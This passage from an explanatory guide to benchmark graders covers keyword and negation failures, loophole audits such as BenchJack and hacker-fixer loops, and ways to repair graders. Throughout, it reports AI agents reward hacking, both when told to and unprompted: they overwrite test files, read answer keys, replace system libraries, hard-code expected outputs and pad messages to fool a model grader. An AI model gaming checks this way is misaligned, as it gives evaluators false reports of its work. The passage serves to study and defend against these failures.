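A language model can usually tell that "not only safe" means safe, but its instructions need to cover hedged answers. The model grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a final answer with the reference and is instructed to reject refusals, incomplete answers and answers that offer incompatible alternatives. A wrong final answer fails even if the reasoning elsewhere in the response is correct. On a set of constructed test cases, the grader made three errors, all on empty answers. A line of code that rejects empty answers would have prevented them.

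*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, measured both kinds of error. For each of 109 criteria, its designers prepared one spreadsheet that met the criterion and one that violated it, then ran the model grader three times on each. The grader accepted violations in 11 of 327 verdicts (3.4%) and rejected sound work in one of 327 (0.3%). It gave both right and wrong verdicts on 11 of the 218 spreadsheets and made no errors on the rest, so the result of a single run would have depended partly on chance.

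Designers can also combine the two kinds of grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a model extracts the answer from the response, and a fixed rule decides whether it matches. For example, the model extracts "2/3" and the rule finds that it equals the target, 4/6. On the database question, the model could reduce "It is not only safe but recommended" to "safe". But if it also reduced "That is not safe" to "safe", the rule could not detect the error.

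### Five answers under each repair

The table applies the repairs to the same five responses to the database question. The correct answer is that a restart is safe, so only the last response should pass. The answer-field results hold if each response ends with the option that matches its meaning. The model-grader results hold if the grader understands the text and follows its instructions.

| Response | Contains "safe" | Whole word "safe" | Whole word, no negation anywhere | Whole word, no negation nearby | Answer field | Model grader |
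|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That would be unsafe." | False pass | True fail | True fail | True fail | True fail | True fail |
| "That is not safe." | False pass | False pass | True fail | True fail | True fail | True fail |
| "Nobody who has read the vendor's manual would call that safe." | False pass | False pass | True fail | False pass | True fail | True fail |
| "It is either safe or unsafe." | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | True fail, unless it guesses "safe" | True fail |
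| "It is not only safe but recommended." | True pass | True pass | False fail | True pass | True pass | True pass |
| **Errors** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **0 or 1** | **0** |

None of the keyword rules catches the hedged answer. A designer could add a rule against "or", but that rule would reject "It is safe whether or not the backup has finished".

For questions with a short answer, it is usually best to have the model write its answer in an answer field, then check that field for an exact match or against a short list of aliases. This avoids most of the problem with negation and is easy to inspect. Longer explanations need a model grader, which the designer should test on negated and hedged answers. Searching for negation near a keyword makes sense mainly when the responses already exist and the designer can't collect them again in another form.

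### A test of stricter rules

Kassis tested rules of this kind on invented answers and real responses. One part of the study used 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's bioinformatics benchmark. An agent running the model Gemini 3.8 Flash analysed the data files for each problem and ended with an answer line. Kassis wrote a rule for each problem, based on the benchmark's marking instructions. The grader standardised capital letters, punctuation, thousands separators and sample names before comparing answers.

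To test the grader, Kassis wrote 32 *adversarial test cases*, which are wrong answers designed to see whether the grader will accept them. They included negated answers, hedged guesses, extra identifiers and numbers outside the allowed range. The default rules rejected only 16 of them. Kassis then tried three stricter rules:

- Reject any answer that contains a negation word.
- Reject any answer that offers alternatives or contains a slash.
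- Reject any answer longer than 15 words.

With all three in force, the grader rejected 31 of the 32 wrong answers and accepted 16 of the 17 correct answers written for the same test. The default rules also rejected the remaining correct answer, because the numeric rule reads only the first number it finds.

The results varied widely by type of rule. Some types check how the answer is arranged. For example, labelled sets require items under the right headings, and key-value pairs require the right value beside each name.

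| Rule | Problems using it | Wrong answers rejected, default | Wrong answers rejected, strict | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases | 22 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Any-of list | 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All-of list | 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Regular expression | 5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Identifier set | 13 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Labelled sets | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
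| Key-value pairs | 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Ordered terms | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Ordered groups | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Unordered groups | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Numeric range | 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| **Total** | **60** | **16 of 32** | **31 of 32** | **16 of 17** |

With their default rules, the three types that search for words or names (aliases, any-of lists and all-of lists) rejected only one of ten wrong answers. These types graded 31 of the 60 problems. The default rules for labelled sets, ordered terms and groups rejected all six of their wrong answers. Wrong answers are less likely to satisfy a rule by accident when the answer must have a particular structure.

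The strict rules' score of 31 out of 32 is limited evidence of how well they work. Kassis wrote both the wrong answers and the rules, and two of the three rules target forms that the wrong answers deliberately used. The correct answers were also an easy test. The first strict rule rejects every answer that contains a negation word, so none of the 16 correct answers it accepted can have contained one. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the strict rules would reject correct answers like "not only safe but recommended".

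### The effect on real responses

Kassis next applied the stricter rules to the agent's actual responses, and no score changed. The agent had made 420 attempts across three prompts and several runs. In 171 of them, it ran out of time or tokens before answering, and 219 attempts earned credit. Stricter rules can only turn passes into fails, so only those 219 scores could have changed. None of the 219 responses contained a negation word, offered alternatives or exceeded 15 words.

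For the first run, Kassis lists a difference of −11.7 percentage points beside each of the stricter rules. This is the effect of the prompts, not of the rules. The agent solved 60.0% of the problems with a one-sentence prompt and 48.3% with a long description of a bioinformatician's work, and the difference was the same under the default rules. Averaged over three runs, the long prompt scored 10.0 points lower, partly because it used up the agent's token allowance faster.

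A different test did find errors that mattered. Kassis wrote 313 *regression cases*, which are fixed inputs with known correct verdicts that a designer can run again after every change to the grader. Unlike the 49 invented answers, which tested each type of rule in general, these cases covered the specific answer key for every one of the 60 problems. They exposed two bugs:

- One pattern expected a sample name such as "sample7", but the normalisation step had already changed it to "sample_7". The grader therefore rejected correct answers.
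- A pattern for "LINE" also accepted "LINE-2", which is a different answer.

Fixing the bugs changed the scores of four attempts, all on the problem with the sample names, and moved the average effect of the long prompt from −9.4 to −10.0 points. The grader had wrongly failed these attempts because of a naming mismatch. Kassis found no errors caused by negation, the more obvious weakness, in the agent's real scores on these problems. Outsiders can't fully check this because the raw responses aren't public. Kassis also works for K-Dense, which produced the long prompts.

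### What the unchanged scores mean

The unchanged scores show that the agent wasn't gaining credit through negated, hedged or long answers, but some of the 219 credited answers could still be wrong. A short, confident wrong answer that matched a loose pattern would pass both the default and the stricter rules.

The answer line probably explains much of the result, since the agent has to give a conclusion there and has little room for discussion. The stricter rules did no harm for the same reason. Negation would be much more common on a benchmark that searches whole responses for keywords, and the stricter rules could reject many correct answers. A designer whose benchmark already uses short answer lines can adopt the stricter rules with little downside, but the study doesn't support using them on free text.

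The result is also limited evidence of what a model would do if developers trained it with this grader. Gupta and Joshi found that the harm from a false pass depends on whether the model produces the faulty response often enough for training to reinforce it. In another of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a grader wrongly rewarded responses that began with "Certainly", and accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, well below the level reached with a sound grader. When a grader gave a faulty reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

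Hedging may be easy for a model to learn, because models already hedge when they are unsure and a keyword search would reward them whenever the answers they listed included the right one. Gupta and Joshi describe a related case from a logic benchmark. The task was to work out a general rule from examples, but the grader checked only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Models trained with reinforcement learning listed the labels instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

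Training can also teach models to avoid false fails. When a grader rejected correct answers in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. A grader that rejects every negation word could teach a model to stop writing "not", even in answers that need it.

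## How reviewers search for loopholes in graders

Kassis knew which weaknesses to test for, such as negation and hedging, but a reviewer of an unfamiliar benchmark usually doesn't. A *loophole* is a gap between what the task requires and what the grader checks. It can be in the grading rule, the answer key or the machine that runs the grader. An *exploit* is a submission that passes through a loophole. Searching for loopholes can take a few minutes or tens of thousands of model runs, depending on the method.

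### Submissions that attempt nothing

The easiest search requires almost no knowledge of the grader. The reviewer submits responses that show no skill, such as an empty answer, the same answer to every question, or a list of every likely keyword. On the invented server benchmark, an empty response correctly scores 0 out of 12, but a list of all the keywords scores 12.

Trivial submissions include a program that always answers "no", which scores 85.5% on IndiaFinBench's contradiction questions, and an agent that does nothing, which passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent built on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. The tasks the idle agent passes ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The grader can't distinguish an agent that read the rules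 and refused from one that did nothing.

In both cases the grader compares correctly, since most of the contradiction questions do have the answer "no" and the database is in the right state. A better comparison rule would therefore not help. The designer has to change the tasks, for example by balancing the answer key or by making the agent give its reason for refusing. Failing that, the designer can publish the trivial score beside the models' scores, so that readers can see that a model scoring 35% did worse than an agent that does nothing, which scores 38%.

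Some designers automatically run trivial submissions through their graders. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Whenever an expert builds a task, a program checks that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting files get the expected baseline score.

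A reviewer who has the reference answer can also damage it and check whether the grader still accepts it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) did this for 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters. A program scaled the reference results, added noise, shuffled rows or replaced values with "not a number", and sent 780 damaged versions to the graders. Thirty-five graders rejected every version whose errors clearly exceeded their stated precision, but the other five were too loose. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when all the requested locations were missing.

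This required no language model, and it found loopholes that a much more expensive search had missed. Rajan also gave an agent up to an hour per task to pass without doing the work. The agent finished its attempts at four of the five tasks with loose graders, and none passed. It was looking for shortcuts, whereas a loose tolerance mostly lets through honest but inaccurate work.

### Reading the grader against the task

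A trivial submission can show that something is wrong, but reviewers have to compare the grader with the task to find the cause. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues bases this comparison on two conditions: a pass should mean that the agent completed the task, and an agent should be able to complete the task only if it has the skill being tested. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second.

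In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the test files. In KernelBench, which tests GPU code, the grader varied the numbers it fed to a program but not the shape or memory layout of the data. Programs that would have failed on other layouts passed, and the measured rate of correct programs was about 31 percentage points too high.

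Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, those tasks may have a shortcut. Accurate difficulty tiers make these patterns easier to spot.

Reading takes expert time, so several teams have used language models to do it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool built for tasks that agents complete by running code. It gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the description of the computing environment. The model identifies what the instruction requires, then checks whether the reference solution does that and whether the script measures it. It also looks for missing requirements and missing software, and merges any findings that a single fix would resolve.

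A task's instruction and grading script can each look sensible alone, which is why reviewers compare them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the instruction asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched the list for drug names. The script therefore rejected work that followed the instruction. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

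BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed. The total number of defects is unknown, so we can't calculate what share it found. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test because experts had independently fixed 24 separate problems in 17 of its 50 tasks. Five models together identified 83.3% of those problems exactly, and the audit of all 50 tasks cost less than $15.

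Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, on a much larger scale, examining 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Where a fixed rule compares a short answer with a reference, as in mathematics, most problems came from ambiguous instructions rather than the grader.

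The 25.7% figure counts suspected faults, some of which are not real. The tool found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had fixed without seeing its findings. Of its 24 findings on those tasks, 10 did not exactly match a known problem, though some of those may be real faults that the maintainers overlooked. When Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on other tasks by hand, eight were fully right. The tool could also read records of agents' runs in the Terminal-Bench test but not in the large survey, so the survey may be less accurate.

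These tools are better suited to finding false fails than loopholes. Auto Benchmark Audit defines a major problem as one that makes the task unsolvable, and both example defects that Tu and colleagues present would penalise correct work. A reviewer who compares a grading script with the task instruction can easily spot requirements that appear only in the script. Missing checks are harder to notice because the reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution that would pass.

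### Building an exploit that works

A reviewer can find out whether a suspected loophole is real by trying to exploit it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool developed at Berkeley that directs a coding agent to do this for a whole benchmark. The team sorted the causes of reported reward hacking into eight classes of flaw, then applied BenchJack to ten agent benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the number of benchmarks on which each class made the main exploit possible. Some benchmarks count towards two classes.

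| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter the grading | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs or interprets material that the agent controls | 2 |
| Instructions to a model grader | Text in the response can sway the model that marks it | 0 |
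| Weak string matching | Keywords earn a pass without the work | 1 |
| Gaps in the grading logic | An easier property than the intended one earns the score | 1 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it doesn't need | 0 |

BenchJack works in three stages. In reconnaissance, the agent installs the benchmark, finds the scoring code and maps every point where the grader uses something the agent can influence. In the flaw scan, it checks the code using the eight classes as a guide, along with programs that search for known risky patterns, and records the location and severity of each suspected flaw. In exploit construction, it writes a submission intended to get the highest possible score without solving any task, then runs and improves it.

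In the last stage, the exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested model. Without these rules, a reviewer could edit the score file directly, which wouldn't show that a model could exploit the grader in a real evaluation.

BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on AgentBench because that benchmark's tasks are too varied for one exploit. The scores are strong evidence because anyone can reproduce them. The agent also listed 219 separate flaws, but a listed flaw is weaker evidence than a working exploit, and Wang and colleagues note that some can't be exploited on their own.

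Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected the entire benchmark, mainly in how it separates the agent from the grader. Weak string matching, which includes the keyword and negation failures, was among the least severe flaws. An agent usually has to exploit keyword loopholes one task at a time, but if it can alter the grader's results, it can pass every task in the same way. Keyword matching would matter much more on a benchmark of written questions, where the model can't tamper with the grader.

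### Models told to pass without solving

BenchJack had access to the benchmark's code, but a model under test usually sees only the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, investigated what a model could exploit from the task alone, using 1,968 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the ordinary task instructions and asked them to find a way to pass without doing the work. The models could not read the graders' code.

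The models found exploits for 323 tasks, which Zhong and colleagues report as 16% of 1,968. Some of the benchmarks share tasks, and Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the 323 but not from the 1,968. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the resulting dataset, gives the number of different tasks as 1,860, and 323 is 17% of that. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models found exploits for 13 of the 89 tasks. *Terminal Wrench* gives slightly higher counts of exploited tasks, 331 overall and 14 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

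The team first made more than 40,000 attempts, an average of over 20 per task, and kept 395 tasks with at least one apparent exploit. It then tried again to exploit those tasks, and confirmed the results with automatic classification and manual spot checks.

A model told to cheat may still pass by solving the task honestly, so a language model read the record of each attempt and classified it as a serious exploit, a minor exploit, an honest solution or a failure to pass. Of the 4,848 passing attempts in the final dataset, it judged 75% to be exploits. Among the attacking models, almost half of Claude Opus 4.6's passes were honest solutions, compared with 13% of GPT-5.4's and 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

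To check the judge, Zhong and colleagues read the attempts in the first 49 tasks for which it had reported an exploit, and they agreed that all 49 could be exploited. These tasks were not a random sample. If they had been, the result would mean that at most about 6% of the reported tasks were likely to be mistakes. The check also covered only tasks the judge had flagged, so it could not reveal exploits the judge had missed.

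The exploits also fell into classes, and one attempt could belong to several. These are some of the most common classes, and the one most similar to the keyword problem.

| Class | Attempts, out of 3,632 |
|---|---|
| The solution passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 |
| The agent writes the expected output without computing it | 1,071 |
| The solution meets the wording of the task but not its purpose | 849 |
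| The agent reads the grader or the answer key | 529 |
| The agent replaces system programs or libraries | 428 |
| The agent adds unused code so that a text search succeeds | 312 |

BenchJack could exploit nearly all of Terminal-Bench's tasks, while another team could exploit only about 15%. The results differ because BenchJack studied the grading system and built one exploit for its shared machinery, whereas the models in Zhong and colleagues' audit saw only the tasks. Bercovich and colleagues emphasise that the exploits they found were specific to individual tasks. A designer who closed the shared loophole could therefore still have 13 tasks with faulty graders.

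### How the attacker changes the count

The number of exploitable tasks an audit finds also depends on how many attempts the attackers make. An attacker with a 5% chance of finding a loophole in one attempt has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 20 independent attempts. An audit with one attempt per task would miss most such loopholes.

Rajan's results show that the share of tasks found to be exploitable depends heavily on the attacking model. He used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and showed the attacking model the tests and the first lines of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 tasks, or 22%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found them for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, an average of 58%. The exploited tasks varied between runs, and the model exploited 35 of the 49 in at least one run. An exploitability rate therefore means little unless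 the reviewer also names the attacking model and the number of attempts.

Deciding what counts as an exploit has almost as large an effect. Rajan compared every passing change with the reference fix, first by text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it only submitted the reference fix, sometimes with trivial edits. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the attacker and could not see any of the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Rajan suggests that when a fix is small, the shortest change that passes the tests is often the fix itself, although the model may also have memorised it.

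A change that behaves differently from the reference can still be correct, because the two may differ only on inputs that the task never mentions. Benchmark designers therefore learn more by counting only exploits that differ on an input described in the task. Under this stricter definition, Claude Sonnet 4's exploit rate falls from 22% to 8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 58% to 22%. The same 49 graders can thus look fairly sound or very poor, depending on the attacker and the definition. The tasks come from only two software projects, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark.

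OWE-Bench shows how a designer can use this method before release. Cole and colleagues told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the intended engineering, and sometimes gave them the grader's source code. An attacker with the code is stronger than the models that will later take the test, so a grader that withstands the attacker is likely to withstand those models. When Rajan attacked 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, the only two successes came from a model that had read the grader.

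### Reading the records of ordinary runs

A model that cheats on request may not cheat when asked only to complete the task. To find out whether models cheat without being asked, reviewers read transcripts, which record the commands an agent ran and the text it wrote. Deciding what counts as cheating is hard, because an agent that looks at a test file may be cheating or may only be checking what format the answer should have.

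Under the strict rule Cole and colleagues adopted for OWE-Bench, a run contains an *exploit attempt* only if the agent takes an action that pursues the score without the intended work, and the commands themselves show that purpose. Examples include altering the grading machinery, recovering hidden answers, and exploiting a gap between the task and its checks. An attempt counts even if it fails or the agent later reverses it. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required. Models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal, so a rule based on stated intentions would make the most candid models look the worst.

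Language models read all 2,912 runs, which came from 14 models attempting each task eight times. People then checked every finding included in the count and confirmed attempts to exploit loopholes in 38 runs, or 1.3%. In ten of these, the program returned stored copies of public example parts instead of converting new drawings. Cole and colleagues consider this the least clear-cut kind of attempt, and without it the rate is 1.0%. They did not count another 11 borderline cases, but published them so that others can apply a different rule.

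Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempts, 11 in 208 runs, and seven of those were on one task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had none. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, a model with no attempts in 208 independent runs could have a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The human check removed false alarms but could not recover attempts that the model reviewers had missed, so 1.3% is better read as a minimum.

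Rates on other benchmarks can be far higher. Zhong and colleagues cite a METR finding that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The models, tasks and definitions all differ from those of OWE-Bench, so the gap doesn't show that newer models cheat less. Differences between the graders may explain part of the gap. OWE-Bench's grader runs separately from the agent with its own copy of the checking code, and none of the attempts to tamper with it raised a score.

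Reviewers can avoid arguing over intentions by planting loopholes and recording which models use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two loopholes, a hidden solution and readable tests, to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Because the designers know where the loopholes are, a program can log their use without a judge. Rajan lists EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench among other test environments built so that the designers know what counts as cheating. The method measures a model's readiness to cheat, but it can't find loopholes that the designers didn't plant, and it gives little evidence of how often a model would cheat on a benchmark without such obvious loopholes.

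### Checking the solutions instead of the conduct

Reviewers can find attempts to cheat by reading transcripts, but a wrong solution can also pass when the agent wasn't trying to cheat. For example, an agent may misunderstand the task and submit a partial fix that passes because the tests are weak. To find these false passes, a reviewer has to examine the submitted work itself.

Rajan searched for loopholes in the grader of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, using 1,344 passing code changes from five of the benchmark's highest-scoring models. A language model wrote test inputs for each task, and a program ran both the submitted change and the reference fix on those inputs. Requiring stronger proof sharply reduced the number of suspected false passes.

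| Standard of proof | Changes | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% |
| Two model reviewers also call it wrong | 47 | 3.5% |
| A stricter model review confirms that it is wrong | 12 | 0.9% |

In the stricter review, the model judged 20 of the 47 changes harmless and was unsure about 15. Rajan calls the remaining 12 a lower bound, and no person labelled any of the cases. He also cites another tool, TestJack, which writes new tests for requirements a solution may violate and keeps only those the reference passes. It rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, close to the share of changes in the first row. The two studies used different models and runs, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that they disagree mainly about how much a difference from the reference proves.

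The high end of the range may be too high, because a test that the reference passes can still require a detail that the task left open, which would make correct solutions look like false passes. The low end misses some real errors, because it counts only those that every reviewer in a series agrees on. Model reviewers also disagree with one another. In a separate set of 169 suspicious changes used as training data, one model labeled 60 as wrong, and a second model labeled 56 of those and 32 others as wrong. People could narrow the range considerably by reading a random sample from each row of the table. The second row has only 47 changes, so a designer could read them all.

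### Exploitable tasks, exploit attempts and inflated scores

These methods measure different things, which reports of benchmark flaws often conflate. The share of tasks that can be exploited depends on the graders and the attacker. The share of runs with an unprompted exploit attempt also depends on the tested models. Score inflation is the number of points that false passes add to a published score.

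| Quantity | Counted in | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tasks | Tasks | 323 of 1,860 terminal tasks; nearly all of WebArena's 812 tasks |
| Unprompted exploit attempts | Runs | 38 of 2,912 runs on OWE-Bench |
| Score inflation | Points | At most 0.13 points for any model on OWE-Bench; 1.4 to 5.2 points on WebArena |

A grader can be easy to exploit even if its faults have little effect on the scores agents actually get. On WebArena, BenchJack could pass nearly every task without solving it, yet Zhu and colleagues estimated that the faults they found raised scores by only a few points. An agent may leave a loophole unused because it can do the task honestly or because it never notices the loophole. On OWE-Bench, only eight of the 38 attempts earned any reward, and no model's rank changed when Cole and colleagues set those eight scores to zero.

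Loopholes can still inflate scores by a lot. Wang and colleagues' BenchJack paper describes IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version history. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%.

When a reviewer knows what share of a model's passes are false, the inflation follows from

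inflation = pass rate × share of passes that are false

If a model passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks and 0.9% of those passes are false, as in Rajan's strictest count for DeepSWE, its score is about half a point too high, ignoring false fails, which lower the score. If 43.5% of the passes are false, the score is about 26 points too high. Rajan's attackers could exploit nine of DeepSWE's 112 tasks, but we can't tell from that count which rate is closer to the true one, because many false passes involve no exploit and most models may never use the loopholes that exist.

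The right measure of a grader's loopholes depends on how people will use the benchmark. Someone comparing published scores needs to know how much the loopholes inflate each model's score, because equal inflation leaves the ranking unchanged, but a loophole that only one model uses can move that model up several places. For a developer who plans to train a model on the tasks, the number of exploitable tasks matters more, even if no current model exploits them, because training can teach a model to do so.

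## Repairing a grader and testing the repair

*Hardening* a grader means changing it so that it rejects exploits but still accepts correct solutions. A change can easily do only one of these. Suppose the team behind the invented server benchmark wants the checkout question's grader to reject "A network switch is failing. Take a backup of the orders database, then lock the switch's configuration." The team adds a rule that rejects any response containing "switch". The old exploit now fails, but "A router is failing. Take a backup, then lock its configuration" still passes. The grader also rejects the correct answer "The backup job locks the orders table. The network switch is fine".

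A repaired grader must therefore reject exploits that the repair's author has not seen, as well as the one that prompted the repair, and still accept every legitimate kind of correct solution. The designer needs to measure both the *attack success rate*, which is how often deliberate attempts to pass without solving the task succeed, and the pass rate of correct solutions. The repair should lower the first and leave the second unchanged. Neither rate means much alone, because a grader that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero.

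A fall in benchmark scores doesn't show that a repair met this standard. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two repairs to a benchmark in which agents attack copies of real web applications with known security flaws. One repair was to tasks in which the agent has to make the application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had been contacted, so an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a complex task of this kind by contacting the server directly. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

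The other repair replaced a keyword check. In these tasks, the agent adds a command to a database query so that the database pauses when a guess about its contents is right. The agent can then work out the data from the delays. The original grader searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, and agents passed by putting it in a part of the query that never ran. Agents now have to extract data from a particular column. This affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

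Zhu and colleagues attribute both falls to the removal of false passes. This is convincing for the forbidden server, because an agent that contacts it directly has not attacked the application. The second fall is harder to interpret because extracting a column takes more work than causing a pause, so some agents that found the real flaw may now fail. Reading the runs that passed under the old rule would show how many caused a real pause.

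### Fixed test suites

The cheapest way to test a repair is to run a fixed suite of cases through the grader, as Kassis did with adversarial and regression cases. A useful suite includes:

- Every exploit found so far, so that a later change can't reopen an old loophole unnoticed.
- Correct answers in varied forms, such as short and long ones, unusual wordings, and answers that contain a negation.
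- Edited versions of the reference solution, where the designer knows whether each edit keeps the solution correct or breaks it.

A designer can make many test cases by editing one reference solution. In the server benchmark, the grader should still pass "The nightly backup locks the orders table" if the designer changes "nightly backup" to "backup that runs each night", but should fail it if "locks" becomes "never locks".

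In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex grader in this way. Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated smartphone, for example to update contacts or order a cab. The grader checks every action that changes something against a list of required actions written by people. Fixed rules check the order and timing of the actions and exact details, such as which email the agent answered. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, has the required meaning.

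Froger and colleagues edited the required actions in ways known to keep or break correctness, then checked the grader's verdicts. They note that such tests catch only behaviour the test writers anticipate, and that edited solutions may not resemble what agents do. They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the grader with a language model that judged everything itself.

| Grader | Verdicts that matched the human label | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs that were accepted |
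|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with a model for free text | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

These figures imply that about a third of the runs were correct. The combined grader accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong runs, while the model alone accepted about a third of them. The combined grader's main weakness was that it failed 5% of correct runs. This rose to 11% when the team replaced the language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, possibly because the team had written the model's instructions with Llama. The increase is a reason to run the suite again even after a change that seems like an upgrade.

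A grader that does well on ordinary runs may still be exploitable when it is used in training. When the team used an early version of the grader to reward an agent in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its message to the user with increasingly complex code. The language model accepted the message even though it contained no useful information. The team added a check on the style of messages, and the exploit did not return in later training.

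### Strengthened code tests

In coding benchmarks, the grader is a suite of tests, so designers repair it by adding tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model first writes extra tests for each task and loosens any that require incidental details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. It then adds tests for code that the fix affects but no test has run.

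In the next stage, a language model edits the reference fix to produce variants that pass the original tests, and three models vote on whether each variant is still correct. The tool adds a test when a wrong variant passes the new tests, and loosens the test responsible when a correct variant fails.

In one task, the fix had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 submitted changes passed it even though they fail when the password is a number. A new test with a numeric password caught them.

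Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. At least one change failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. Without the edited fixes, that number was 198, so the edited fixes exposed weaknesses that running more of the code did not.

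The new tests were also sometimes too strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 whose tests still required details specific to the reference fix, even though the tool had tried to remove such requirements. They corrected these tests before computing the results above. With the 53 tasks excluded instead, the tests reject 1,683 changes, about 15% of the total. Yu and colleagues call 10.6% (53 of 500) the false-fail rate, but it is the share of tasks with an over-strict test. The share of correct solutions that those tests would have rejected could be higher or lower.

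*TestJack* (2026) writes new tests for each submission instead of one improved suite for all of them. The tool also reviews each failure before rejecting a submission. It rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks, three of which had been designed to avoid weak tests. A cheaper version, which shares tests between submissions, found 72.4% of the same failures at 15.4% of the cost on three of the benchmarks.

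As with the tool's results on DeepSWE, some of the rejected runs may have been correct. A designer who adopts strengthened tests should therefore have people read a random sample of the newly rejected submissions.

### The hacker-fixer loop

A fixed suite contains only the exploits that someone has already found. Zhong and colleagues automated the search for new ones with a *hacker-fixer loop*, in which three language-model agents have separate jobs. The attacker tries to pass without solving the task, the fixer repairs the grader, and the solver attempts the task honestly. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the unchanged task. If it fails them all, the task is excluded, because the solver couldn't reveal whether a repair was too strict. Each round then has three steps:

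1. **Attack.** The attacker gets up to three attempts, and after a failure it sees a summary of what it tried. If all three fail, the loop stops and declares the grader robust against this attacker.
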